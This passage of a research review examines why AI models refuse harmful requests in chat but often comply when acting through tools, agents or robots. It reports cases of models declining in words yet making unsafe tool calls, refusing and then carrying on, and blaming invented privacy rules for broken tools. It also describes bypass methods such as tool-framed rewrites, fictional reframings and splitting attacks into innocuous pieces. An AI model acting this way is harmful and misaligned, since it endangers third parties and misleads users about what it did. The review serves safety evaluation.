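*Mind the GAP* is good evidence that a refusal in words does not show that the model took no action. It cannot show how well refusals carry over from chat, because the models had tools in every run. (Gupta and colleagues describe it as also posing each request in plain chat, but its design has no such condition.)

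### Chat compared with tools

Gupta and colleagues compared models' responses to the same requests with and without tools. Their 2,304 prompts pose each request three times, once in chat without tools, once with tools, and once with tools and added pressure to comply. Half of the requests are harmful, so each of the five open models received 384 harmful requests in all three versions. A rule scored the tool calls, and a language model judged the chat replies.

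The table splits the harmful requests by how the model responded in chat. The middle results column gives the conditioned divergence under ordinary prompting. The last column is calculated from the paper's totals.

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call with tools, if refused in chat | Unsafe call with tools, if not refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
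| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that a model's refusal rate in chat is a poor guide to how safely it uses tools. This is true when comparing models, since Qwen and Llama refused about equally often in chat but Qwen's divergence was more than twice as high. Within a single model, though, a refusal in chat somewhat predicts safer tool use on the same request. Llama was about half as likely to make an unsafe call for a request it had refused in chat as for one it hadn't. For Qwen, the difference was small.

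Llama's figures are less certain than the others. It made unsafe calls for 29% of all the harmful requests in this comparison, but for 45% to 61% in samples of the tool prompts that Gupta and colleagues used for later experiments. Qwen's rate varied much less, from 46% to 54%.

*Tool-Framing Bypasses LLM Safety* (2026) rewrites each harmful request as a series of tool operations that look legitimate one by one. It compares 1,040 of these rewritten requests with direct versions in 13 categories of harm, under instructions that cast the model as an agent. The refusal rate fell from 85.2% to 45.0% for GPT-OSS-20b, from 76.9% to 46.3% for DeepSeek-Chat and from 80.7% to 69.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. This means that GPT-OSS did not refuse the rewritten versions of at least 47% of the requests it refused when direct, compared with at least 13% for Claude.

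Models complied with more than half of the rewritten requests involving fraud or discrimination, but mostly refused those involving hate speech. This makes sense because fraud can consist of steps that are harmless on their own, such as creating an account and sending an invoice, while a hateful message is still hateful when a model passes it to a tool.

The study's drops count lost refusals instead of unsafe calls, so they are not directly comparable with conditioned divergence. A model that stops refusing may still do nothing harmful. The drops also depend on how the study detected refusals. An early version of *gpt-oss-redteam*, a software package with the same name as the one the study released, checked only for a simple refusal phrase and gave every tool a single text field. If the published study used a similar check, it would count any reply containing only a tool call as a lost refusal,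 even if the call was harmless.

### When avoiding tools looks like safety

*Mind the GAP* counts every run without a tool call as free of forbidden calls, which affects its comparison of models. If z is the share of runs with no tool call, and s is the share of the remaining runs with no forbidden call, then

share with no forbidden call = z + (1 − z) × s.

Under the neutral prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 called no tool in 74% of runs, and 24% of its other runs contained no forbidden call, so 80% of all its runs were free of forbidden calls (0.74 + 0.26 × 0.24 = 0.80). DeepSeek called no tool in 7% of runs. Among runs with at least one tool call, the share with no forbidden call ranged from 11% to 24% across the six models. Cartagena and Teixeira infer that Claude's lead comes mainly from avoiding tools, not from better judgement about which calls to make.

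This inference goes too far, because making no call is usually the right response to a harmful request. Suppose two bakery assistants each receive 100 requests to email the secret recipe. One declines 90 without calling a tool and sends 10 emails, while the other declines 10 the same way and sends 90. If the tester counts only runs with a tool call, both score zero for refusal. Excluding the other runs discards those refusals, so models that refuse at very different rates can get similarly low scores.

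Distinguishing caution from a general reluctance to use tools requires knowing how a model treats harmless requests. Claude made no forbidden calls in 648 runs with legitimate requests, but Cartagena and Teixeira do not report how often it used the permitted tools in those runs. Gupta and colleagues do report this for their models. Llama called a tool for 83% of harmless requests, more than twice as often as Command R, so Command R's low divergence is partly due to a general reluctance to call tools. When the five models did call a tool for a harmful request, the call was unsafe 73% to 100% of the time.

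Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, used a closer control. They gave seven small open models a web address and asked them either to use the page for a harmful purpose or to summarize it. The models fetched the page for 95% to 100% of the summary requests and 8% to 90% of the harmful ones. Three commercial models fetched it for 93% to 99% of the summary requests and 21% to 44% of the harmful ones. Since all of these models could use the tool, they probably didn't fetch the page in the other harmful cases because of the harmful purpose.

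However, a model could still give a harmful answer without calling the tool. Mistral-7B fetched the page for only 7.8% of harmful requests, the lowest rate of the seven models, but it often answered from its training data instead. Harmful answers after a fetch made up 7.8% of all its responses, and harmful answers without a fetch made up another 59.5%, for a total of about 67%. Only two of the other models gave harmful answers more often, but scoring only the tool calls would have ranked Mistral-7B as the safest of the seven.

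### Tools or wording?

Gupta and colleagues and the tool-framing study both changed the wording of requests along with the tools, so the wording could explain part of their results. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, tested this by leaving the requests unchanged. They took harmful requests from AgentHarm, a collection of agent tasks, and kept only those that do not hint at a particular tool. They then changed the context around the requests in steps, using three wordings of each instruction and eight samples per wording.

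The table shows how often eight open models refused. In the second column of results, the system prompt described the model as an agent, but the model had no tools. In the third, the model could see the tools but was told to reply in prose. In the last, it was told to carry out the request with a tool.

| Model | Plain chat | Agent prompt only | Tools visible | Told to use tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
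| GPT-OSS-20b | 99.8% | 98.1% | 88.9% | 79.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1% | 99.0% | 78.7% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 81.1% | 29.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 94.5% | 92.1% | 85.7% | 67.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.1% | 96.3% | 55.1% | 9.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 93.5% | 94.0% | 87.1% | 78.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.2% | 97.4% | 71.5% | 60.7% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 72.5% | 80.6% | 64.2% | 45.4% |

Describing the model as an agent made little difference or slightly increased refusals. Making the tools visible reduced refusals in all eight models, and telling the models to use them reduced refusals further. These drops are the strongest evidence that tools themselves weaken refusals, since the request stayed the same. When tools were present, Rodríguez and colleagues counted a model as complying only if it called the function that the request was about. They would have counted a harmful answer in prose as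 a refusal, so the true drops may be larger.

The plain chat rates are harder to interpret because the requests ask for actions that a model cannot perform without tools. The models also declined 30% to 82% of harmless requests in plain chat, often because they could not carry them out. For harmful requests, at most 5.2% of responses gave lack of tools as the only reason for declining, so the lack of tools explains little of the drop for most models. But the two Llama models usually declined without giving a reason, so the 84-point drop for Llama 3.1 8B is the least certain of the eight.

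Most of the models in these comparisons are open and fairly small. Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026), in *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, tested larger ones, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on harmful requests that combine a picture with a question. The tools let the model zoom in, label objects, read text in the picture or run code on it. With tools, all 11 models failed to refuse more often, by 2.3 to 12.6 percentage points (5.7 on average). The failure rate rose from 20.8% to 25.5% for Claude Opus 4.7 and from 14.6% to 16.8% for GPT-5.4.

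Takehi and colleagues also measured the effect of tools separately from that of the prompt's layout. For five commercial models, adding tools raised failures by 3.8 points with a minimal prompt and by 4.2 with a structured one. The structure itself changed the rate by at most half a point. Replacing the zoom tool with a fake that returned the original picture made almost no difference. So access to tools weakens refusals in larger models too, but only slightly in this setting.

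Model size is probably not the only reason for the smaller effect. These tools only help the model examine a picture, and the harmful result is still a written answer, the kind of output that safety training covers best. In the other studies, the harmful result is often the tool call itself.

Pressure in the prompts may also cause unsafe calls. *Mind the GAP* uses seven kinds of harmful request, most of which add something meant to overcome a refusal, such as an unscrupulous persona, a false claim of authority or an invented emergency. Only one is described as a direct request with no such addition, and the main results combine all seven, so the rates of forbidden calls might be lower for plain requests. This objection applies less to the mismatch between what a model says and which tools it calls, because both come from the same run.

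Gupta and colleagues' results suggest that pressure is not necessary for unsafe tool calls, since all five models made them without it. Adding pressure raised divergence from 52% to 66% for Qwen and from 29% to 35% for Mistral, but left it unchanged or slightly lower for the other three. It is unclear whether the same holds for commercial models, and newer versions have since replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2.

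### What system prompts change

A safety instruction in the system prompt helps, sometimes a great deal. In *Mind the GAP*, adding one raised the share of harmful requests that led to no forbidden call for all six models, by 15 to 42 points. GPT-5.2 gained the most, rising from 31% to 73%. Nearly all of its gain came from using tools less, as the share of its runs without any tool call rose from 22% to 67%. Among the runs that did call a tool, the share without a forbidden call rose only from 11% to 15%, which alone would have raised the total by about 3 points.

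The developer wants fewer tool calls for harmful requests. But Cartagena and Teixeira do not report how many legitimate tasks the models still completed under the safety prompt, so we don't know whether it also made the models complete fewer of those.

Gupta and colleagues used similar system prompts. The table shows conditioned divergence for each.

| Model | Neutral | Safety | Tool-encouraging |
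|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 63% | 39% | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 37% | 11% | 25% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25% | 3% | 20% |
| Mistral-7B | 25% | 23% | 49% |
| Command R 7B | 8% | 4% | 18% |

The safety prompt nearly eliminated the divergence for Gemma but barely changed it for Mistral. Part of each change may come from chat, because the prompt also applied there and could alter which requests the model refused.

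Encouraging tool use had less predictable effects. It increased divergence for Mistral and Command R but lowered it for the other three. In *Mind the GAP*, it made DeepSeek look much safer, because the model called no tool in 35% of runs, up from 7%. Cartagena and Teixeira could not explain why an instruction to use tools had the opposite effect. Developers therefore need to test the exact system prompt they plan to use.

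A developer can also put the warning in the tool specification. Nawal and colleagues tried a safety warning in the system prompt, a tool description that discouraged harmful use, and both together. These measures reduced fetches for harmful requests by 14.2 points on average, but with both in place the models still fetched the page for 6% to 72% of those requests. But in a similar test in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, the system-prompt warning raised the rate for the small model Qwen-2.5-3B from 67.2% to 82.4%, although it lowered the rate for the two larger models in the comparison.

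In *Mind the GAP*, software that blocks forbidden tool calls reduced how often such a call led to personal data in the reply. Under the neutral prompt, the share of runs where this happened fell by 6 to 31 percentage points. The software had no detectable effect on how often models attempted forbidden calls, though the test could have missed an effect smaller than about 10 points.

The models may have made some of those attempts because they believed something else would check them. In one run, Claude identified the request as manipulation in its reasoning, then tried to read four passwords and keys because the tools had their own access controls. Software did block those calls. Every model's system prompt also included instructions for what to do "if a tool call is denied", which implies that someone is checking permissions. A test without that sentence would show how much of the problem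 comes from models leaving the decision to the software.

Safety wording can also make a model appear to refuse when a tool has actually failed. In *Guardrails as Scapegoats*, Singh (2026) gave four older models harmless requests and made the tools return empty or broken data without an error message. With a neutral system prompt, the models blamed an invented restriction, such as a privacy rule, in 0.25% of runs. After Singh added a sentence about protecting privacy and confidential information, they did so in 3.95%, most often when the tool was supposed to fetch a medical record. These weren't refusals, because the model had already called the tool and couldn't answer only because it got no usable data.

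## Refusals in multi-step agents and robots

An agent often needs several tool calls to do what a user asks, and the harm may not be visible in any one of them. Suppose someone asks the bakery's assistant to pass the moonberry recipe to a rival shop. The assistant searches a shared folder, copies the recipe into a new document, looks up an address and emails the document. Only the email harms the bakery, and on its own it looks like any other email with an attachment.

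### What several steps add

Some harmful tasks consist entirely of ordinary actions. *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken As Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of logging in to a website, which becomes harmful when an agent keeps guessing the password to someone else's account. A user can also divide the work so that the model never learns the goal. Anthropic describes ten sessions in which testers gave Claude Fable 5.1 small, generic pieces of a cyberattack without showing it the target. Six sessions produced no working attack. In the other four, a weaker model supplied the parts that made the pieces dangerous.

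More steps also mean more chances to refuse. If an agent refuses with probability q at each step and a refusal ends the run, the chance that it completes k steps is

(1 − q)ᵏ.

With q at 10% and eight steps, that is 43%. This assumes that the agent judges each step afresh, which it may not do.

An agent may have to predict what its action will cause. In chat, a user who asks for dangerous instructions usually says what they are for, but a command to move an object may be dangerous only because of what happens to the object afterwards.

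### Agents in 2024

Two studies of models that are now outdated compared agents with chat. In *AgentHarm*, Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues (2024) wrote 110 malicious tasks, each requiring two to eight different tools. The tools were imitations that affected nothing outside the test. For some tasks, the researchers also wrote a similar request that a chatbot could answer without tools.

| Model | Refused in chat | Refused as an agent |
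|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.7% | 50.0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 88.6% | 81.8% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 93.2% | 86.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95.5% | 88.6% |

GPT-4o's drop in refusals is large, but the Claude models' drops may rest on very few prompts. The paper reports a sample of 76 tasks, yet every percentage in the comparison corresponds to a whole number of tasks out of 44. If the sample was 44, each Claude model refused three fewer tasks. The agents' default system prompt also told them to call all necessary tools and ask no follow-up questions, which encourages compliance.

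Kumar and colleagues tested agents that operate a web browser. They wrote each of 100 harmful behaviours as a chat request and as a browser task, changing as little as possible between the two. For example, a request to outline a plan became a task to send the plan by email. GPT-4o attempted 12 of the behaviours in chat and 74 as a browser agent. The researchers then rewrote the tasks that the agent had declined, using methods such as fictional or urgent framings, and the agent's total rose to 98.

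Therefore, 62 points of the rise from 12 to 98 came with the change of setting and 24 with the rewriting. The 24 points partly reflect repeated tries, because the researchers prepared three rewritten versions of each task. They also didn't report trying the rewritten requests in chat, so the result doesn't show that agents are easier to persuade than chatbots.

The split was very different for most of the other models. The agent based on o1-preview attempted 13 behaviours when asked directly and 63 after the requests were rewritten, so the browser setting can account for at most 13 of the 63. For Llama 3.1, the figures were 10 and 73. Only GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo complied with most of the browser tasks when asked directly.

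The length of the agent's input does not seem to explain why models refuse less often as agents than in chat. When Kumar and colleagues put a web page of about 25,000 tokens before each chat request, only Gemini 1.5 gave more harmful answers. The kind of harm mattered more. The agents based on o1, Claude and Llama refused most tasks that involved writing harmful content, and most of their failures to refuse were on tasks where the harm came from a series of clicks.

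*A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes a similar result for another web agent, which failed to refuse 46.6% of malicious tasks although its underlying model refused all of them in chat. The conditioned divergence is therefore at most 46.6%, and it could be lower because an agent that doesn't refuse may still fail to do anything harmful.

### Refusing late, or refusing and carrying on

A chat model normally refuses before any harm occurs, but an agent may refuse after it has already acted. Andriushchenko and colleagues checked every message in a run for refusals because some came after several tool calls. They also scored each run for harm, mostly by fixed rules, and gave partial credit for partly completed tasks.

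The two measures can move separately. Some providers let a developer force the model to call a tool. With this option on, Claude 3 Opus refused 84.5% of the tasks, almost the same as the 85.2% without it, but its average harm score doubled from 14.4% to 29.5%. If ρ is the refusal rate, and hᵣ and hₙ are the average harm scores of refused and other runs, the overall score is

H = ρ × hᵣ + (1 − ρ) × hₙ.

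Solving this for hᵣ with the published figures shows that the refused runs' average harm score rose from about 4% to about 20%. Some of that score probably came from early steps such as a search, so Opus didn't necessarily complete a fifth of the tasks it refused. But a tester who looked only at the refusal rate would have concluded that forcing a tool call made no difference.

An agent may also refuse and then continue with the task. In one log that Kumar and colleagues reproduce, o1-preview's task was to get past the security question on another person's account. It apologized and declined five times, then clicked on the question to see whether it could choose one it could answer. The researchers point out that the model seemed to be refusing to answer that particular question rather than refusing to help with the break-in.

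The software evidently kept asking for the next action after each refusal. If so, each extra step raises the chance that the agent will act at least once. If an agent has a 90% chance of refusing at each step, independently of the others, it will act at least once in 65% of ten-step runs. A developer can avoid this by ending the run at the first refusal.

Newer models may object sooner. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 tends to raise concerns about a request's end goal earlier than Sonnet 4.6, for example by asking what an item is for before starting to make it. But Anthropic also reports that experts who reviewed long conversations with Claude Mythos 5.1, the version of Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards, found that it sometimes helped before establishing the user's intent and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. The experts reviewed conversations, not agent runs. In an agent run,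 the harm from a late objection depends on whether the earlier steps can be undone. For example, someone can delete the bakery assistant's copy of the recipe, but can't take the recipe back once the assistant has emailed it to the rival.

### Five hazards on a table

*Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models still refuse when they control a robot. Its benchmark, RoboHarm, has five tasks for a two-armed robot.

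| Task | What the robot has to do | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Doll | Stab whichever object is not the bread, which is a baby doll | Apparent violence |
| Burner | Put a can of compressed air on a burner | Explosion |
| Toaster | Put a screwdriver into a toaster | Electric shock |
| Brick | Put a lithium power bank into a pot of water | Fire |
| Pour | Pour containers labelled ammonia and bleach into one cup | Toxic gas |

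The doll instruction is explicitly to stab something, but the other four sound ordinary. The burner instruction mentions only a can, so the model has to recognize what kind of can it is and predict what heat will do to it.

The researchers gave these tasks to seven models: Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 from Anthropic, Gemini 3.8 Flash from Google, and GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra from OpenAI. They kept the tasks and objects the same and varied the interface, first in text and then in a simulation of the robot. Each text rate is based on 350 samples and each robot rate on 175 trials.

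| Interface | What the model does | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Text from a user | Gives step-by-step instructions for the named objects | 73% |
| Text as a robot | Gives its plan, having been told that it controls a robot | 84% |
| Program | Writes Python code for the robot, without camera images | 25% |
| Gripper control | Looks at camera images and sets the gripper's position | 19% |
| Gripper control with names | Does the same with a list of the objects | 18% |
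| Joint control | Looks at camera images and sets the angles of the joints | 19% |

Models refused less often when they had to produce output that would move a robot, even if that output was only a program. The program interface used no images, so poor vision cannot explain the drop there. Just telling a model that it controlled a robot did not weaken its refusals.

The comparison with the object list is the most informative because the models knew what the objects were in both settings. They refused the burner, toaster and brick tasks in 172 of 210 samples when they gave a plan in text, but in none of the 105 trials when they controlled the gripper.

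The doll task partly reversed this pattern. Both Claude models agreed to every text request from a user about the doll, but agents refused the doll task most often, in 18 of 35 trials with gripper control. Working through a robot therefore removed many refusals and probably added some, but a pooled refusal rate shows only the net effect.

### On a physical robot

Sun and colleagues repeated the tasks on a physical robot with all the models except GPT-6.1 Sol. In 612 trials with gripper control, these six models refused 18% of the time, compared with 19% in simulation and 72% in text. GPT-5.6 Sol had refused every text request and GPT-6 Sol 76% of them, but neither refused in any of their 201 combined trials on the robot. The similar refusal rates in simulation and on the robot suggest that testers can do much of this work without a robot.

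Under joint control, refusal rates in physical trials and simulation matched less closely. Astra, Fable and Gemini refused 41% of 252 physical trials, compared with 31% in simulation. Part of the difference came from Astra, which refused half of its toaster trials because it could not verify that the toaster was unplugged and cool.

The 18% refusal rate depends heavily on the doll task and would be about 8% without it. With gripper control, the models refused 70 of 118 trials with the doll, but only 8 of 254 with the burner or brick and none of 120 with the toaster. Stabbing a doll looks violent but injures nobody, and Sun and colleagues accept that it is not intrinsically violent. The models mostly carried out the other tasks, even though those could hurt someone nearby.

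The study has some limits. Each task has only one wording and few trials per model, and a language model labelled the simulated runs. All five tasks are hazardous, so the results don't show how often the models would refuse safe ones. The researchers warn that a model that suspects a test may refuse more than it would elsewhere, in which case the true refusal rates are even lower.

### Perception, foresight and refusal

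Before a robot can refuse a hazardous task for the right reason, three things have to happen. It has to recognize the object, foresee the harm and decide not to cause it. If a is the chance that it recognizes the object, b the chance that it then foresees the harm, and c the chance that it then declines, the chance of such a refusal is

r = a × b × c.

The transcripts from the physical robot contain four patterns, and three of them correspond to these factors.

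The most common failure is in perception, which lowers the value of *a*. GPT-6 Sol never recognized the doll, and both Sol models described it as something like a white bag. A model that identifies the object as a bag has no reason to refuse to cut it open, so this is not a failure of refusal.

Reasoning failure lowers b. Claude Fable 5.1 read both labels in 21 of its 22 pouring trials with gripper control, but still attempted the pour in 18 of those 21. For Fable, a was about 95%, and b × c was at most 3/21, or 14%. In the burner task, the models never mentioned pressure, explosion or flammability in the 174 runs where they complied, although the same models named these dangers in text.

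Alignment failure lowers c. In three attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol identified the doll correctly and stabbed it anyway, although it had refused every time when given the same object list in text. This is the clearest failure of refusal, but the task is the least harmful.

The remaining pattern, perceptual uncertainty, led to refusals for fragile reasons. Of the 69 doll refusals that came before the robot moved, 35 were based on the possibility that the doll was a real infant. A sharper camera might have removed that doubt and prevented those refusals. Another 22 were based on what the doll represents.

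Sun and colleagues conclude that the drop from text to robot control is a failure of alignment to generalize, not a lack of information. The object list is evidence against poor perception, but it doesn't rule out poor foresight. A model can correctly identify the can of compressed air it is holding but, while planning the gripper's movements, fail to predict what the burner will do to the can. The transcripts suggest that this happened often, though a model may also predict a danger without writing it down.

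To distinguish a failure to refuse from a failure to notice the danger, a tester could pause the robot just before the dangerous step and ask the model what might go wrong. If the model names the explosion and then continues, it has failed to refuse, but if it stops, it probably hadn't thought of the danger. Because the question is itself a hint, the tester should also ask it during safe tasks and check how often the model stops.

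Both failures can endanger people near the burner, but developers need to distinguish them to choose the right training. A model that fails to recognize the danger may need practice in predicting the results of its actions, while one that recognizes the danger and continues needs safety training that covers physical tasks.

Only 12 of the 214 refusals on the physical robot came after the task had begun, usually when its wrist camera showed the object up close. In 11 of the 12, the sign of danger was already legible in the first image. The models seem to have checked for harm once at the start, so the extra steps gave them few extra chances to refuse.

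### Have newer models narrowed the gap?

Developers now test for malicious use of agents before releasing a model. The table combines three tests from the system card that Anthropic published in September 2026. The model passes the chat test if its response does not help with the harm, whether or not it refuses. The coding test is the one with 61 forbidden requests in Claude Code. The computer-use test has 112 harmful tasks that require operating a computer, such as collecting data on people without permission.

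| Model | Harmless responses in chat | Refused malicious coding | Refused malicious computer use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 94.67% | 90.3% | 85.71% |
| Mythos 5 | 97.09% | 90.7% | 85.71% |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% | 83.6% | 93.75% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 90.7% | 84.68% |

Every model scored 3 to 13 percentage points lower on both agent tests than in chat. But the chat and agent tests are not matched. The chat test covers 16 policy areas in seven languages, while the coding test covers only cybersecurity. A chat response can also be harmless without being a refusal. The chat scores were measured without a system prompt. With the system prompt from Anthropic's consumer app, this model's chat score rose to 99.53%, which would make the gap look larger.

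Of the four models, Opus 5 refused least often in the malicious coding test and most often in the malicious computer use test, so a single refusal rate for "agents" would be misleading.

Refusal rates have not improved steadily across releases. *Claude Code*, a set of notes quoting an earlier system card, gives refusal rates for malicious coding of 80.94% for Sonnet 4.6, 83.31% for Opus 4.6 and 96.72% for Mythos Preview. Sonnet's rate then rose to 90.7% and fell to 85.2% with version 5.5. Opus's rate stayed within three points, and the Mythos models' rate dropped to about 90%. Anthropic likewise reported that Mythos 5 scored between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview on the company's coding and computer-use safety tests.

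Small changes in these figures mean little, because Anthropic revises the coding test between releases. Mythos 5.1 scored 90.3% in one system card and 88.5% in a later one. A smaller gap between chat and coding scores is also not always an improvement. From Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1, the gap shrank from 6.4 to 4.4 points only because the chat score fell.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra acts more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol when users ask it to carry out harmful tasks with tools, such as committing fraud or helping to plan an attack. The test covers the model's actions as well as its final reply, so an agent can't pass by acting harmfully and then apologizing. OpenAI builds its tests from difficult real conversations, including cases that earlier models handled badly, so the scores are useful for comparing models but don't show how often an agent fails in ordinary use.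 Astra also improved in chat, so its safer use of tools doesn't show that the gap between chat and agent tasks has narrowed.

Claude's refusal rates on agent tasks are surprisingly close to those from 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 85.2% of the main set of tasks in *AgentHarm*, and the models in the table refused 84% to 94% of Anthropic's own agent tasks. The newer tasks may well be harder, so this doesn't rule out progress. Anthropic could measure the gap between chat and agent refusals directly by turning each of its 112 computer-use tasks into a chat request for the same content or plan and giving both versions to every new model.

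## Why refusals carry over only partly, and what restores them

Suppose the bakery's assistant refuses to give out the moonberry recipe in chat but emails it to anyone who asks. Its training may not have included refusals in email. It may recognize the problem but have a stronger tendency to finish tasks. Or the description of the email tool may interfere with whatever makes it refuse. The developer needs to know the cause because each one needs a different fix.

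### Four explanations

*Jailbroken* (2023), a study of early models such as GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, proposed two explanations that researchers still use. One is mismatched generalization, in which a model can do a task that its safety training did not cover. The other is competing objectives, in which the model's tendency to be useful conflicts with its tendency to refuse. Work from 2026 adds that a prompt's format may weaken an internal signal that leads to refusal, and that safe behaviour may generalize less easily than ability.

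| Explanation | Why the refusal is lost | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Safety training left out the task | Refusals taught in chat don't help with the task, but refusals taught in the task do |
| Task pull | The model recognizes the harm but finishes the task anyway | The model describes the request as harmful and still complies |
| Input format | The format weakens the model's internal refusal signal | The same content in another format restores the signal |
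| Inherent difficulty | The safe way to do a task varies more between tasks | Ability carries over to new tasks better than safety does, even when the model has learned both equally well |

All four can be partly true. For example, a format may weaken the signal because the model never practised refusing in that format.

### Too few refusals outside chat

Fu and colleagues suspected in 2023 that safety training had a coverage problem, but they called this speculation and tested it only indirectly. If safety training used mostly short questions, a model should refuse long documents less often. In most tasks, Llama 2 did process the longest harmful documents most often, but Chu and colleagues later found that length alone made little difference to most models.

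Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026) ran a much better test in *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*. They put 15,401 harmful questions about pictures to five models in two ways. One version asked for an answer in words, and the other asked the model to mark the answer on the picture with a point or a box. Similarly, a customer could ask the bakery's assistant which jar in a photo holds the secret ingredient, or ask it to draw a box around the jar.

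The models refused 62.9% of directly harmful questions when answering in words and 19.4% when marking the picture. The gap was also large for questions that invite stereotypes (75.9% and 16.7%) and questions about physical safety (43.8% and 12.7%).

The researchers then trained one of the models, Qwen3-VL-8B, on different mixtures of refusals. The table shows how often it refused directly harmful questions and harmless ones from MOSSBench, a test of over-refusal.

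| Refusals in the training data | Harmful, marking the picture | Harmful, in words | Harmless, in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added training | 9.7% | 78.0% | 15.3% |
| In words only | 1.8% | 86.5% | 27.3% |
| Marking only | 94.2% | 95.6% | 55.0% |
| Both | 96.5% | 92.9% | 24.7% |

After the model learned to refuse in words, its refusal rate for requests to mark pictures fell in all three kinds of harm. Part of that fall may come from the 1,548 ordinary marking examples in the training data, which gave the model more practice at complying with marking requests. Refusals taught through marking did carry over to words, but the model refused over half of the harmless questions when its training included no examples in words.

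This is strong evidence for the coverage explanation, but it doesn't exclude the others, since enough practice could also overcome a strong pull or a weak signal. Refusals also spread to a new subject once the model had learned them in the right form. After training on both forms, the model refused to mark the picture for 68.9% of physical-safety questions, up from 4.9%, although it had trained on no questions of that kind. It refused for 97.2% of questions about harming people, but only 59.0% of those about damaging a robot and 64.0% of those about damaging property.

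Guard models, separate classifiers that screen requests and responses, show a weaker version of the same pattern. When *UniGuard* (2026) left records of agents' actions out of the training data, its guard model's score fell from 66.40 to 62.35 on one agent benchmark and from 64.78 to 60.45 on another. Leaving out chat prompts, replies or conversations made little difference, probably because the base model already handled chat well.

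### The pull to finish the task

VisionReasoner-7B, one of the models Shayegani and colleagues tested, writes out its reasoning before it answers. For questions that invite stereotypes, its reasoning supported refusing 64.5% of the time, but it marked a target in over 99% of its answers, so it often complied despite that reasoning.

This could mean that the tendency to complete the task was stronger, or that the model had never learned to answer without a box. Shayegani and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by telling models they could refuse by returning placeholder coordinates. VisionReasoner still refused less than 5% of the time, so the lack of a way to refuse was evidently not the main problem, although adding a refusal option helps many models with multiple-choice questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did refuse more of the physical-safety questions with the placeholder (73.2%,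 up from 39.6%), but a general instruction to refuse dangerous requests produced most of the same gain (65.9%).

Older results from Fu and colleagues also suggest that models tend to finish the task they are given. Llama 2 translated 2.3% of their most harmful documents when it received them on their own, but 43.9% after it had worked on a harmless document in the same conversation. The harmless document contained no argument for complying, so the model seems to have continued a pattern of helping without checking each new text.

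The best evidence on current tool use comes from an experiment by Rodríguez and colleagues. Models that could already see the tools refused less often when the prompt also told them to use one. The request and the tools were the same, so the instruction caused the further drop.

### How tool descriptions weaken the refusal signal

To study refusals inside a model, researchers record its activations, the numbers that it computes as it processes a prompt. They average these over harmful requests and over harmless ones, and subtract one average from the other. The result is the refusal direction. If μ₁ and μ₀ are the two averages, the direction is

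r = (μ₁ − μ₀) / ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖,

and a new prompt with activations h gets the refusal score s = h · r. A higher score means that the prompt looks more like the harmful requests. In some models, adding this direction to the activations makes the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it makes the model refuse less.

In *Tool Specifications Matter*, Pan, Yang and colleagues used this method to find which part of an agent's prompt weakens refusals. They took 400 harmful requests for tool use and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 change each one as little as possible to make it harmless. Llama 3.1 8B refused 58% of the harmful requests in an ordinary chat prompt. It refused 3% of the same requests in an agent prompt with a role description, instructions for using tools and the tool specifications.

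They then used AUROC to measure how well the refusal score separated harmful requests from harmless ones. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They calculated the refusal direction from chat prompts and added the parts of the agent prompt one at a time.

| Prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | Mistral-7B |
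|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.927 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| Chat with padding to match the agent prompt's length | 0.916 | 0.867 | 0.904 |
| Role description added | 0.933 | 0.894 | 0.916 |
| Instructions for using tools added | 0.891 | 0.863 | 0.885 |
| Tool specifications added | 0.740 | 0.786 | 0.815 |
| Same specifications as plain text | 0.885 | 0.845 | 0.898 |
| Same format with made-up words | 0.776 | 0.770 | 0.827 |

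The tool specifications caused the largest drop in refusals in every model, and the results with the padded chat prompt show that length alone does not explain the drop. Rewriting the JSON specifications as plain text, with the same tool names and explanations, restored nearly all of the refusals lost to the specifications in Llama, about three quarters in Qwen and all of them in Mistral. Keeping the JSON but replacing meaningful words with invented ones helped little or not at all. The format therefore seems to matter more than what the tools do.

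About half of the drop in separation, from 0.927 to 0.740, came from harmful and harmless requests becoming harder to tell apart. The rest came from the difference between them shifting to another direction, since the separation rose to 0.834 when Pan and colleagues recalculated Llama's refusal direction from agent prompts.

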